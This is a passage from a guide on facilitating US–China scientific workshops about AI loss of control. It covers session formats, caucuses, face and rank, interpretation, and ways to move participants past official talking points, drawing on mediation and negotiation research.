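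Kaufman offers a partial remedy for large plenaries. Each side gets two chairs in the middle, and only the people in them speak. Anyone else who wants to speak taps someone from their own side on the shoulder and takes that seat. Four people talk at a time, while twenty others can follow and join in. This doesn't add speaking time, though, and a junior scientist may hesitate to tap the head of the delegation.

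The facilitator should end a plenary when people start addressing their own colleagues instead of the other side. For example, if two Americans contradict each other about whether companies would report incidents to a government, the rest of their delegation will want to sort this out in private, and a caucus is more useful than another round of statements.

### Caucuses

A caucus lets a delegation discuss its own disagreements in private. Twelve Chinese scientists from companies and universities, for example, won't all think alike about loss of control, and they may not want Americans listening while they find out where they differ. They can also tell the facilitator things they thought unwise to say in the plenary.

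Welton, Pruitt and McGuillicuddy (1988), in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, expected people in a caucus to be less defensive and more willing to offer solutions, and mediators to build rapport more easily. But they also saw a danger that people would attack the other side more freely when it wasn't there to reply.

The evidence on early caucuses comes from mediation. Swaab and Brett (2007), in *Caucus with Care*, analysed 1,381 labour and family mediations in the Netherlands, using questionnaires that mediators filled in immediately afterwards. Parties were more likely to settle and had less personal conflict at the end when mediators had met them separately before the first joint session. These meetings worked best when mediators used them to build trust. When mediators used them to push a settlement proposal, settlement was no more likely and more conflict remained.

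It is less clear whether early caucuses also made the parties' goals more compatible. The abstract of *Caucus with Care* reports that they did, while a summary by the Resolution Systems Institute, an American organisation that works on mediation, reports no effect.

This was a survey, not an experiment, and the mediators both decided when to hold a caucus and judged the results. In family cases they held fewer early caucuses when personal conflict was high, so some of the apparent benefit may come from easier cases. In most of these disputes, a private meeting would also have involved only a few people, whereas a scientist in a caucus of twelve still has an audience, which may include a competitor or a superior. The individual calls before the workshop are probably closer than its caucuses to what Swaab and Brett studied.

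Still, it seems wise to keep proposals out of the first caucus. The facilitator can ask what surprised people in the plenary and what they think the other side misunderstood. Proposals can wait until the second day, when an exercise of Kaufman's may help. Each side spends twenty minutes alone listing at least five major concessions it could live with and at least five minimum demands. The two sides post their lists, and mixed teams spend another twenty minutes looking for an accommodation. Scientists can't make concessions on behalf of a government, so in the invented meeting each side could instead list measures it would be willing to recommend at home and assurances it would need from the other country.

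Both sides should caucus at the same time and for the same length, or the side left waiting will wonder what the other is planning. Forty-five minutes to an hour is usually enough. If the Americans begin explaining to one another why Chinese laboratories behave as they do, they should return to the joint session and ask the Chinese scientists.

### Mixed breakout groups

Most of the joint work has to happen in small groups with members from both sides. With twenty-four people, four groups of six work well, each with three American and three Chinese scientists. That way, nobody is the only person from their country in a group, which matters later when members have to explain the group's ideas to their own delegations.

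A shared profession probably helps such groups, though no controlled experiment seems to have tested this in a problem-solving workshop. Kelman and Cohen saw advantages in working on specific practical problems. But a shared profession doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Kaufman once worked with a group, mostly hydrologists, from countries that shared rivers. Those upstream wanted different things from those downstream. He told them about two families who fought over an egg until it broke. One family had wanted the yolk for mayonnaise and the other the white for meringue. The hydrologists already had a common technical language, but they still needed to ask each other what the water was for.

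When the third party forms the groups, each should include at least one pair of scientists from opposite countries who do similar work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, because they can explain each other's terms to the rest. A group of only testers would be more comfortable, but would probably produce only a testing plan.

Some people should not be in the same group. A scientist speaks less freely in front of her own supervisor. If a Chinese company has been accused of copying an American company's models, it would also be unwise to put an employee of each in the same group of six unless both agree. The third party can send each participant the proposed groups in advance and let anyone ask privately to move.

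A small group is ready to report when it has an idea that several members from each side think is worth discussing, or when it can describe a disagreement in words that both sides accept. If the group is stuck because nobody in it knows a particular fact, the facilitator can bring in someone from another group who does, without calling everyone back.

### The Fermeda workshop

Progress made in small groups can still be lost in the plenary. In August 1969, Leonard Doob and his colleagues from Yale brought six people each from Somalia, Ethiopia and Kenya to the Hotel Fermeda, in the mountains of northern Italy. Somalia claimed border regions of Ethiopia and Kenya where many Somalis lived. The organisers hoped the participants would all agree on a proposal to resolve the dispute.

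According to Du Pisani's account of the two weeks, the organisers formed two mixed groups, each with three people from every country, and added American trainers and organisers. During the first week the groups examined how they behaved as groups and did exercises in which participants could compete or cooperate, but they did not discuss the border. Some exercises put at least one person from each country in the same team, which Doob thought strengthened personal ties across the borders.

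In the second week each national delegation met alone to list its own grievances and to predict those of the other two. Two of the three delegations failed to put themselves in the others' place, and the exercise broke down. A planning committee of participants then sent everyone back to the two mixed groups, each of which worked out a proposal that its own members accepted.

But the full assembly could not agree on a joint proposal. According to Winkler, who follows an account by Kelman, the trust that had grown in the small groups did not carry over. In some cases a quarrel broke out within a group because others accused a participant of compromising too much and acting against the national interest.

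The people who ran the workshop had several explanations. Doob blamed rivalry between the two mixed groups, divisions within the national delegations, and an assembly that was more political and less spontaneous than the small groups. He also mentioned a participant who had come to disrupt the meeting and was drunk most of the time. Charles Ferguson, one of the trainers, thought the small groups' success had made agreement harder, because each group was committed to its own proposal. His colleague Richard Walton thought there had been too little time for the delegations to build relations among their own members, for the assembly to learn to work together, and for people to sleep on the proposals before submitting them.

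One workshop can't show which of these explanations is right, but organisers can plan for splits within delegations, which both Doob and Walton stressed. At Fermeda, members of the same delegation spent days in different groups, grew attached to different proposals, and then discovered their disagreements in front of everyone.

The workshop was more successful as education. Fourteen of the eighteen participants filled in a questionnaire as they left, and all of them reported that they understood the other countries' views better to a "large" or "very large" extent. Half thought the workshop had produced innovative ideas only to a small extent. A year later Doob interviewed thirteen participants. Most felt closer to the others than before, but their opinions on how to resolve the conflict had hardly changed.

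### Reporting back and preventing disavowal

Given what happened at Fermeda, it seems unwise to send a proposal straight from a mixed group to the plenary. In the invented meeting, each delegation would first discuss all four groups' drafts in a caucus. The three Americans from each group would explain to the other nine how their group arrived at its draft and what the Chinese members had found difficult about it. The facilitator could then ask which sentence would be hardest to defend in Washington. If someone is going to accuse a colleague of giving too much away, it is much better to do so in the caucus than in the plenary.

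When each delegation reviews ideas in caucus, its most cautious member can block every interesting one. Facilitators can limit this by letting a caucus request changes to an idea or mark it as unsupported, but not delete it. The final list can then include ideas that neither delegation endorses, without the names of the people who proposed them.

The third party can reduce rivalry between the groups by reshuffling them after the caucus. It can form four new groups, each with three members from each country and at least one member from every old group. Each new group revises one of the drafts, with someone who helped write it there to explain it. By the end, most people have worked on two drafts and have less reason to fight for one.

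Each group should choose two reporters, one from each country, before it starts work, so that they know to take notes. The reporters present the group's idea together, along with the strongest objection the group heard. If an American reports alone, the Chinese delegation will tend to take the idea as an American proposal, and the Chinese members of the group will find it harder to admit they helped write it. The head of a delegation should not be a reporter, because anything he presents will sound like his delegation's position.

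The session for these reports should be for questions only. Four five-minute reports in a 45-minute session leave 25 minutes, or about one minute per person, which is too little for a debate. The debate can take place the next morning, after everyone has had a night to think about the drafts and the delegations have met again.

### The closing session

In the closing session, the participants agree on what they may tell others, who will brief whom, and how to describe the status of the list, for example as "ideas discussed by individuals". If a newspaper later obtains the list, a delegation that helped choose this description has less reason to disown the people who wrote the ideas. Kaufman also recommends preparing for the return home while the participants are still together. At Fermeda, news of the workshop reached important officials in all three governments, but most participants told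 Doob that they had made no great effort to pass on what they had learned.

The main risk at this point is rushing to produce a joint statement. Kaufman points out that agreement in unofficial talks has little value in itself and will attract little interest at home unless it addresses each community's real concerns. Two ideas and a clear description of one disagreement would be more useful to an official than a page on the importance of safe AI.

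### A timetable for the invented meeting

The following plan assumes that the third party has already called every participant and met separately with each delegation to prepare. It needs at least four facilitators, one per mixed group.

| Time | Format | Task |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 1** | | |
| 9:00–9:45 | Plenary | Introductions, ground rules and agenda |
| 10:00–11:30 | Plenary | Each side sets out its concerns about loss of control; the other asks questions to clarify |
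| 13:00–14:30 | Mixed groups | What each participant expects the other country to do in an emergency, and why |
| 15:00–15:45 | Caucus | What surprised us, and what the other side misunderstood; no proposals |
| 16:00–17:00 | Plenary | Each side puts its questions to the other |
| **Day 2** | | |
| 9:00–10:30 | Mixed groups | Tabletop exercise on an AI incident |
| 11:00–12:30 | Same mixed groups | Each group drafts one idea and notes the main objection |
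| 13:30–14:30 | Caucus | Each delegation discusses all four drafts |
| 14:45–16:15 | New mixed groups | Each group revises one draft |
| 16:30–17:15 | Plenary | Joint reports and questions, without decisions |
| **Day 3** | | |
| 9:00–9:45 | Caucus | Second thoughts about the revised drafts |
| 10:00–11:30 | Plenary | Debate on which ideas to take home and which disagreements to record |
| 11:45–12:30 | Plenary | What participants may tell others, and who will follow up |

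The plan contains 375 minutes of plenaries, 360 of mixed groups and 150 of caucuses. If everyone speaks equally and the facilitators say nothing, each scientist can speak for about 16 minutes in the plenaries, 60 in the mixed groups and 12.5 in the caucuses, or almost an hour and a half in all. If the whole meeting were held in plenary, each would get 37 minutes.

Some sessions will run over. The tabletop exercise is the easiest to shorten or drop, since the groups can draft ideas without it. The caucus on the second afternoon is the session to keep at full length, even though it will seem the obvious one to cut if the mixed groups are getting on well, as they were at Fermeda.

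## Handling face, rank and language in US–China meetings

The timetable gives each scientist almost an hour and a half to speak, but some will use only a few minutes. A Chinese participant who says nothing all morning may be afraid of embarrassing someone. That would be a matter of face, the standing a person or delegation has in the eyes of others, which people can protect, give to one another or lose. But he may also have instructions, a superior sitting beside him, or too little English to break in. A facilitator who guesses wrong, for example by assuming the reason is face, can make things worse.

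### What researchers have measured about face

The main research model is face-negotiation theory, which the communication scholar Stella Ting-Toomey proposed in 1988. It holds that people everywhere care about face but differ in whose face they worry about. People in individualistic cultures, who tend to put their own goals first, mostly protect their own face, while people in collectivistic cultures, where the group comes first, pay more attention to the other person's. According to the theory, concern for one's own face leads people to dominate a conflict, while concern for the other's face leads them to avoid it or look for middle ground.

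Oetzel and Ting-Toomey (2003), in *Face Concerns in Interpersonal Conflict*, tested this on 768 students from China, Japan, Germany and the United States. Each student recalled a recent conflict with someone of the same sex and ethnic group and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. The analysis pooled the Chinese students with the Japanese and the Americans with the Germans. The last column below estimates how much the two groups' answers overlap, assuming bell-shaped distributions of equal width.

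| Average score | China and Japan | US and Germany | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other's face | 3.43 | 3.15 | 84% |
| Concern for one's own face | 3.65 | 3.55 | 95% |
| Avoiding the conflict | 3.03 | 2.16 | 65% |
| Dominating | 3.07 | 3.05 | 99% |
| Seeking middle ground | 2.97 | 3.22 | 88% |

If you picked one student at random from each group, the East Asian student would show more concern for another person's face only about 61% of the time. The results on concern for one's own face went slightly against the theory.

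The only large difference between the country groups is in avoidance. When Oetzel and Ting-Toomey allowed for students' face concerns and self-image, the statistical effect of country group on avoidance fell only from 0.41 to 0.36, so something else about the countries must account for most of the difference.

Other results make it still harder to predict a scientist's behaviour from nationality. Smith, Easterbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Is an Emphasis on Dignity, Honor and Face...*, asked students in 24 countries whether the people around them took extreme care not to embarrass others. After a correction for differences in how people use rating scales, Beijing scored −0.13, close to South Carolina (−0.18) and Iowa (−0.24) and well below Hong Kong (0.27). These scores come from a single question, so their exact order means little, but they don't support the idea that students in Beijing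 follow a code of face that Americans lack.

Ting-Toomey's 2005 revision of face-negotiation theory added that people protect their own face more when the other party is an outsider or differs in rank, and when the issue is important, according to Lun, Smith and colleagues (2023) in *Need for approval from others and face concerns...*. A US–China meeting on loss of control meets all these conditions for both delegations. Lun and colleagues also cite an experiment by Aslani and others in which Chinese students negotiating with outsiders were more competitive than Americans. The Chinese delegation may therefore be less deferential than an organiser expects.

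### Culture, politics or rank

Students recalling quarrels are very different from senior scientists discussing a security problem. The best evidence on actual US–China meetings comes from a series of Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons that ran from 2004 to 2019, usually twice a year. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) reviewed the series in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*. Their review gives the American side's account, since both men had taken part on that side and a US defence agency funded both the talks and the review.

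In the early meetings, the Chinese participants brought stilted prepared statements, especially on Taiwan. After three to five years they were telling the Americans which subjects were under debate in Beijing, and from the late 2000s they regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Officers from China's missile force stayed away at first. Then they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, and later they moved to the table and presented papers. None attended the last meeting, in May 2019. Santoro and Gromoll suspected that the reason was immigration problems or a protest against American sanctions.

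Chinese culture cannot have changed that much in fifteen years, so the pattern suggests that permission and politics mattered more. But it doesn't rule out face, because the revised theory also predicts that participants would become less guarded as they got to know each other and stopped being outsiders.

People on both sides also have to report home. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a former senior US official said someone at every meeting was probably there to collect information on the Americans. The official didn't mind, because reports would get the Americans' ideas to Beijing faster. The American team had met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to see them again afterwards.

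In a public webinar in January 2025, panellists' willingness to speak depended on the topic (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?*, 2025). Two Chinese members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue gave different views on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking. Dong Ting said that many Chinese experts thought a breakthrough was possible within about five years. Lu Chuanying, after stressing that he spoke only for himself, doubted that current methods would get there. But when the moderator asked how the two countries' militaries differed in their use of AI, no panellist from either country answered. "Crickets," said the American panellist Jacquelyn Schneider, who added that no one there could speak for either military.

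The most useful evidence that culture also matters comes from Taiwan, where people share many Chinese traditions but are not governed by Beijing. Friedman, Chi and Liu (2006), in *An expectancy model of Chinese–American differences in conflict-avoiding*, gave people in Taiwan and the United States the same scenarios and found that those in Taiwan were more inclined to avoid conflict, a difference that mainland politics can't explain. Culture probably affects how people disagree, while politics and rank probably decide much of what they will discuss.

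A facilitator can look for signs of each:

- If the problem is face, a participant will hold back whenever someone might be embarrassed, even over a mistake in a colleague's slide.
- If it is political, she will discuss the slide freely but stop at chip exports, at dinner as well as in the plenary.
- If it is rank, she will start talking when her superior goes to another group.

A proper test would follow the same scientists through sessions with and without their superiors, on sensitive and routine topics, and put the same questions to scientists from Taiwan or Singapore. Nobody seems to have done this for Track II talks.

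A tactful private invitation to speak can help someone who is quiet because she fears embarrassment. Someone under instructions not to speak can't accept it, and repeated invitations may get her into trouble. The facilitator should therefore ask once, in private, and accept a refusal.

### Heads of delegation and speaking order

Each side can read the rank of the other's delegates as a message, even when none is intended. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, reports that the seniority of the Chinese participants fell sharply from 2018 and that much of the funding then stopped. Organisers should therefore choose the two heads of delegation together, before inviting anyone else. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, has led the American delegation to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

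Finding counterparts of equal rank is harder for AI scientists than for officials. A 34-year-old who runs a research team at an American company may have more influence than a 70-year-old member of a national academy, but seating them as equals could offend the older scientist. The third party can send each side short biographies of the other's participants and ask which of them would be a suitable counterpart for the head of its own delegation.

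The heads of delegation should open and close the meeting and see the facilitator at the end of each day. They shouldn't answer first on every topic, because their juniors can then only agree with them or contradict them. On technical questions it is better to start with whoever did the work and move up in seniority. The facilitator has to clear this order with both heads beforehand. Ideally the head invites the junior colleague to speak, which preserves the head's authority and gives the colleague permission. For example, a head might say, "Dr Lin ran these tests, so I would like her to explain them."

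Some other arrangements also help junior scientists:

- Everyone sits at the table. A back row tells people that the organisers don't expect them to speak, though a newcomer who asks to listen for the first day should be able to.
- Before a discussion, all participants spend three minutes writing down an answer. A person who has written something finds it easier to read it out.
- The facilitator asks juniors what they have seen in their own work, not whether they agree with their professor.
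- The two delegations take turns to go first, except where the third party has agreed on another order because one side has more to lose.

At the start of each nuclear meeting the organisers said that everyone was speaking in a private capacity, and the US officials repeated it before their own remarks. When a Chinese scientist says "this is only my personal view", she is probably about to say something worth hearing, though an American may take the phrase as an evasion. Asking her whether her ministry agrees would be a mistake.

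### Correcting mistakes and refusing proposals

Suppose the head of the Chinese delegation quotes an outdated test result for an American model. If an American corrects him at once, he may defend the figure just because twenty-three people are watching. If the facilitator mentions the error to him during a coffee break, he can correct it himself when the session resumes. If the group is about to build an argument on the figure, the correction can't wait for a break, and the facilitator can say, "I have seen two numbers for this. Could one person from each side check before we go on?" The facilitator should do the same for the head of the American delegation if he misdescribes a Chinese regulation.

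A Chinese researcher who has spent years defending papers at international conferences may find so much delicacy insulting, since scientists correct one another's numbers all the time. The third party can ask about this in the calls before the meeting.

Refusals are more difficult, because a polite no can sound like a maybe. For years the Americans in the nuclear dialogue asked for official talks. The Chinese usually replied that Beijing would agree "when the conditions are ripe", but nobody explained what the conditions were. Some Chinese participants did give reasons, such as fear that Washington would press China to reveal more about its forces. By the mid-2010s several of them wanted official talks themselves, and one complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". The Americans grew impatient and eventually suspended the series.

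It helps if the meeting doesn't need everyone's agreement. Pugwash (2019), an organisation that brings scientists together on arms control, reported that a meeting in Shanghai made no attempt to reach consensus and encouraged participants to share different views. In the invented meeting, a delegation can refuse a draft by marking it as unsupported in its caucus on the second afternoon. Afterwards the facilitator should ask the head of that delegation in private whether any change would make the idea acceptable, and whether the objection is his own or his government's. If he is firm that no change would, the facilitator tells the other head so plainly, also in private. This protects the first delegation's standing and saves the second from working on a proposal the first won't accept.

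### Meals and breaks

Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, told a Brookings audience that side conversations and dinners had been "incredibly powerful" in building trust. When the pandemic moved the talks online, the participants already knew each other. In the nuclear talks, people used breaks to explain what they had meant in the full session. Chinese participants stopped Americans in the hallway to warn them that Japan might drag the United States into a war.

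The invented meeting leaves both evenings free. One could be a dinner at mixed tables, with an interpreter at each, no speeches and no pressure to drink. Nobody should take notes. Participants should be free to bring a colleague to any private conversation, since a Chinese scientist may not want to be seen alone with an American, and an American with a security clearance may have to report the contact.

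### American habits

In *Conflict management style*, Morris, Leung and colleagues (1998) surveyed young managers in four countries and found that the Chinese relied more on avoiding conflict and the Americans more on competing. Avoiding conflict was associated with valuing conformity and tradition, and competing with valuing individual achievement. In a meeting, a competitive American may answer every question first and mistake the other side's silence for agreement. A facilitator can count to ten before letting anyone fill a pause.

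Another habit is to use the dialogue as leverage. Santoro and Gromoll write that Washington warned for years that it might stop supporting the nuclear talks unless Beijing agreed to official ones. To add pressure, it offered to brief the Chinese in detail on its 2010 nuclear policy, but only at an official meeting. The Chinese declined, and the Americans lost a chance to explain the policy.

Americans can also sound like teachers. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop called one exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who learned from it that they couldn't just talk about principles. That may be accurate, but Americans would probably resent it if a Chinese participant described them this way in a newspaper.

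Americans also have things they cannot say in public. The Chinese delegations wanted the United States to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could hit the other with nuclear weapons even after being attacked first. The Americans readily admitted in the room that this was already true, but explained that no president could say so to voters, Congress and allies. If a Chinese delegation had done the same, many Americans would have called it saving face.

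### Interpretation, and what happens without it

In consecutive interpretation, the speaker stops every minute or two and the interpreter repeats the passage in the other language. If the repetition takes as long as the original, a 90-minute session contains 45 minutes of content. An interpreter who needs only 80% of the speaker's time raises this to 50 minutes. In a plenary of twenty-four people, that gives each person about two minutes to speak. If all the joint sessions in the timetable used this method, each scientist's total speaking time would fall from about 88 minutes to 50. The caucuses would lose no time, because each delegation can hold them in its own language.

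Because consecutive interpretation is slow, listeners get time to think, speakers have to be brief, and anyone who knows both languages can catch a mistake. It is therefore a good choice for agreeing on the exact wording of an idea.

In simultaneous interpretation, the interpreter talks while the speaker talks, and the audience listens through headsets. This adds almost no time to the meeting but costs more. Interpreters usually work in pairs and relieve each other every twenty or thirty minutes, so four mixed groups meeting at once need eight of them. Mistakes are harder to notice, and an interpreter who is unsure of a term has no time to ask and will choose a translation. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told DefenseScoop that where Americans said "system", the Chinese term might translate as "platform". The interpreters need the slides and a list of technical terms several days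 ahead.

Machine interpretation is cheap and can cover every small group, but its mistakes can look like finished sentences. The automated transcript of the Brookings webinar has Lu stressing "humor in the loop", evidently for "human in the loop", the principle that a person should take part in an AI system's decisions. It also turned "AGI" into "a guy" when Schneider, a native speaker, said it. The transcript is almost two years old, but the software only had to transcribe English, not translate it. Newer systems will make fewer such errors, but in a discussion about keeping humans in control, one would be enough to start an argument. Participants would also worry about which company could hear them, as they would with an AI facilitator. Machine interpretation is safest as a backup, run on a computer with no internet connection and checked by a human interpreter in the room.

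The cheapest option is to hold everything in English. Many Chinese AI scientists read and write it every day, but they may find it harder to interrupt an argument in English than to follow a paper. A person speaking a second language may need a few extra seconds to form a sentence, and by then an American has changed the subject. A professor who is eloquent in Chinese may say little to avoid sounding hesitant in front of his students. A former student with an American doctorate then ends up speaking for the delegation, whatever her rank, and the Americans conclude that the professor is shy or under orders to keep quiet.

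Asking for an interpreter in front of everyone can be embarrassing, so the organisers should provide one even if all twelve Chinese scientists say they don't need it. For the invented meeting, a sensible compromise is simultaneous interpretation in the plenaries and one interpreter in each mixed group. The groups can work in English, but anyone may switch to Chinese, and the interpreter translates only those remarks. Americans should speak slowly and avoid baseball metaphors. Handing out the main questions in both languages the evening before would also help participants who are less fluent in English.

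### The "75% safety level"

The former official quoted by DefenseScoop recalled a discussion about acceptable error rates in military AI. A Chinese official said something like "we need a 75% safety level". The Americans asked in disbelief whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident. He said yes, and asked what the result would be: "One dead American?" The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking, but called the exchange "pretty contentious". No Chinese account seems to be public, so the wording and tone rest on one American's memory.

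Taken literally, the first remark means that one use in four could end in an accident. It is hard to believe that any armed force would want such a weapon, if only for the sake of its own soldiers. He could have meant several other things:

- A system must pass 75% of its tests before it moves to the next stage of development.
- It must cause 75% fewer accidents than the system it replaces.
- The testers must be 75% confident that its failure rate is below some limit. For a limit of 1%, that would take 138 trials without a failure, while 95% confidence would take 299.
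- He had no particular quantity in mind and named a figure to provoke the Americans or to see what they would say.

The Americans chose the most alarming interpretation of what he had said and asked him whether he meant it. After that, any explanation would have looked like a retreat in front of both delegations. That may be why he went further. In Oetzel and Ting-Toomey's data, students who worried more about their own face were also more likely to try to dominate the argument. But this is a guess, and he may just have been callous.

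A facilitator has the best chance of helping right after the number comes up, before anyone reacts to it. The facilitator could ask, "Seventy-five percent of what?", which is an ordinary question among engineers. The facilitator could then ask him for one example of a system that would pass and one that would fail, and ask the Americans what level they would require and how they would measure it.

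After the remark about a dead American, the facilitator has to do more than ask a technical question. If he laughed it off, the Americans would think he didn't mind, while demanding a public apology would probably provoke a second insult. He could say, "I don't want to pass over that. We are talking about people's lives, on both sides. Let's take ten minutes." During the break he would see the speaker alone, tell him how the remark had sounded, and ask what he had meant by 75%. He would also speak to both heads, so that neither delegation spent the break preparing a reply.

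When the session resumes, the speaker can explain the number himself. If the remark was a bad joke, the facilitator should let him say so briefly and move on. If he stands by it, the Americans should be able to answer, and nobody should excuse it as a cultural difference. Both delegations could then complete the same sentence in writing: "In 1,000 uses of this system, we would accept at most ___ attacks on the wrong target." Their answers would be in the same unit, and the Americans would have to give a number too.

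An American in the invented meeting could just as easily give the dubious percentage. If he says that his company's monitoring catches 95% of dangerous actions by its AI agents, the facilitator should ask which set of actions the 95% refers to, how the company knows about the actions it missed, and how many actions the agents take in a day.

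## Moving participants beyond official talking points

A facilitator can ask about a dubious percentage, but statements such as "AI must always remain under human control" or "American leadership is the best guarantee of safe AI" are harder to respond to, because nobody in the room can tell whether the speaker means them. The Chinese participants in the nuclear talks had years to move beyond prepared statements. The invented meeting lasts two and a half days, so its organisers have to make it easier for participants to depart from theirs.

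### Why people recite

Some participants have to report home, or expect a colleague to report on them. A scientist whose institute wants an account of the trip may need to state the official position once, just so she can report that she did. Others fear that an employer or a ministry could punish them for departing from the official line, so they stick to approved statements.

These pressures weaken the method's underlying assumption that people without authority can speak freely. A participant who has no power to make concessions may still have to answer to the people who sent her. *Negotiation in Leader and Delegate Groups* (1967) reports an experiment in which leaders were more open to influence from other leaders than delegates were from other delegates. It also notes that delegates more often split the difference, while leaders more often adopted one side's position.

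A participant may also believe the official talking points. Cafferty and Streufert (1972), in *Intergroup Conflict and Attitudes Toward the Opponent*, put 136 students into teams of four for a simulated international conflict. Two members of each team made the decisions and two handled information. In half the teams, the two pairs worked in separate rooms and talked by telephone. The information handlers in those teams had little part in the decisions, and they rated the enemy less harshly than all the other participants did. If this holds outside the laboratory, a scientist who helped draft export controls may think worse of the other side than a colleague who only read about the controls.

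Finally, some participants recite talking points to test the other side. They state a position in its most uncompromising form and watch whether the others get angry, argue or ask a question.

| Reason for reciting | What the facilitator may notice | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting home | The speaker reads a statement once, early on, and relaxes afterwards | Putting the statement on record in writing |
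| Fear of punishment | The wording stays the same whoever asks, and further questions bring no new reasons | Formats that hide who said what |
| Conviction | The speaker adds reasons and examples of his own | Asking what evidence would change his mind |
| Testing the other side | The speaker overstates the position and softens it after a calm reply | Asking which part matters most |

Nobody seems to have tested these clues, and one person can have several reasons at once. A facilitator who can't tell which reason applies should assume that the speaker is afraid, because frightened participants have the most to lose if the facilitator misreads them.

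### What listeners can learn from a recited position

Listeners learn something from a recited talking point if people who believe it are more likely to say it than people who don't. For example, an American participant might think there is a 50% chance that a Chinese colleague considers the risks of AI manageable. If 90% of people who believe this would say so at the meeting, and 60% of people who don't believe it would also say so, hearing the colleague say it should raise the American's estimate only to 60%.

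A scientist at a workshop might call the risks unmanageable, against her side's official line. A listener might have been 50% sure beforehand that she believed this. If 20% of scientists who believe it would say so, and only 2% of the others would, he should now be about 91% sure that she means it. These figures are invented, and they assume that nobody told her to appear candid. But they show why one departure from the script can be more informative than a morning of official statements.

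Listeners can also compare what a participant recites with the official text. A speaker who leaves out a clause or adds an example may be showing which part she cares about. A statement that is routine from one side can be unusual from the other. In the Brookings podcast, Edelman says the idea that technology moves faster than government is a cliché among Americans, but he thought it significant to hear this from Beijing about its own government.

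### Making it easier to say something else

The simplest technique is to exchange papers before the meeting. Each delegation sends two pages on its country's position, and the facilitator announces at the opening that everyone has read them and that they are part of the record. Participants who have to report home have then fulfilled their duty to present the official position. This also saves time, since three-minute statements from twenty-four people would take 72 minutes.

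Papers can expose differences that participants miss in conversation. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the Americans and the Chinese talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both sides put their views in print. But papers help only if people read them and the chair stops anyone who starts reading one aloud. A ministry that has to approve a paper may also remove anything interesting, so each participant could bring one technical question that she can't answer herself. Such a question is less likely to need approval.

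A participant who won't disagree with her government may still be willing to describe a disagreement among other people. Rouhana lists learning about the other side's political needs and constraints among the aims of workshops, and a facilitator can ask about these with a question like, "Which part of this do experts in your country argue about?" The question is safest when the disagreement has already been published. For each country, the facilitator could bring two published articles that contradict each other. Both delegations should answer the question, and nobody should ask a speaker which article she agrees with.

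Concrete cases help because participants can rarely settle them with slogans, which is why the specialists who met in Thailand moved from principles to cases. Cases for AI scientists should be fictional, since someone in the room may have worked on a real incident. Each case also has to make participants choose something, such as who would shut a system down.

Anonymous polling suits people who are afraid, but anonymity is easily lost in a small group. If all twelve members of a delegation vote the same way, everyone knows how each of them voted. If one dissents, the other eleven may try to find out who. The third party should therefore use paper ballots and publish results by delegation only if every answer was chosen by at least three people in each delegation.

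Survey researchers sometimes use a stronger protection. Each person secretly flips a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a yes doesn't reveal anyone's real view. If sixteen of the twenty-four scientists say yes, the best estimate is that eight would truthfully say yes, because about half of the other sixteen would get heads and say yes anyway. But the coin flips could easily put that estimate off by eight in either direction, so the method is almost useless with so few people.

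An unattributed draft lets participants contribute ideas without having to put forward proposals of their own. The facilitator writes half a page based on the discussion, leaves out all names, and asks both delegations to edit it. They should edit on paper or through one typist, because a shared document may record who changed what.

When the facilitator brings back a revised draft, it helps to explain which comments led to the changes. In *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation*, Ward, Disston and colleagues (2008) had 39 students who supported legalising marijuana negotiate with an opponent who was secretly working for the researchers. She told some students she had changed her proposal because of what they had said, and told the others she had prepared it beforehand. Students who were told they had influenced the proposal rated her concession larger (4.05 against 3.45 on a seven-point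 scale) and were more likely to accept it, though they did not find the proposal significantly more attractive. Her claim to have been influenced was untrue, and a facilitator who invents such influence will lose the trust of both delegations when someone compares the drafts.

### Restating the opponent's view

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and peace researcher, wanted each speaker in a debate to begin by describing the opponent's view until the opponent was satisfied with the description. The speaker would then say under what conditions that view would be right, and only afterwards argue against it. Rapoport studied conflict with mathematical models, but according to *Tit for Tat and Beyond*, a tribute to his work, he did so with real people in mind.

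The psychologist David Johnson later taught a similar rule for ordinary conversation. *The integrative negotiating procedure* (2014) summarises it as restating what the speaker says, feels and means, to the speaker's satisfaction, before replying. But Johnson had also found that the technique has limits.

*Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1966) describes an experiment on role reversal with 80 male high school and college students. Each student believed he represented a group with a view on a court case, though the other members he heard were voices on a tape. Representatives of opposing groups then met in pairs, and each had five minutes to present his own group's position. In the role-reversal condition, each spent the next five minutes presenting the other's position, and they continued to reverse roles while negotiating. In the comparison condition, they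 spent those five minutes on rebuttal and then negotiated freely.

Johnson told all the students that their positions were opposed, but this was true for only half of them. Their positions were opposite answers to the same question, while the other students' positions concerned different questions and could both be right. Johnson expected role reversal to help when the positions were compatible. When they weren't, Johnson expected it to do harm by clearing up "benevolent misunderstandings" that had made the two sides seem closer than they were.

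Students who reversed roles learned the opponent's position better than students who argued their own case. They also felt better understood by the opponent when the positions were compatible, but less understood when they were incompatible. With incompatible positions, role reversers whom the experimenter rated as highly involved or skilled also changed their private attitudes less and saw the two sides as less alike. So restating an opponent's position can harden a dispute, although the number of agreements, willingness to compromise and the students' ratings of each other did not follow the expected pattern.

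Muney and Deutsch (1968) also studied role reversal in *The effects of role-reversal during the discussion of opposing viewpoints*. Later writers have cited the two experiments together as evidence that people who reverse roles may reveal so much that they cannot reach agreement. That claim is stronger than the results Deutsch reported, at least for Johnson's experiment.

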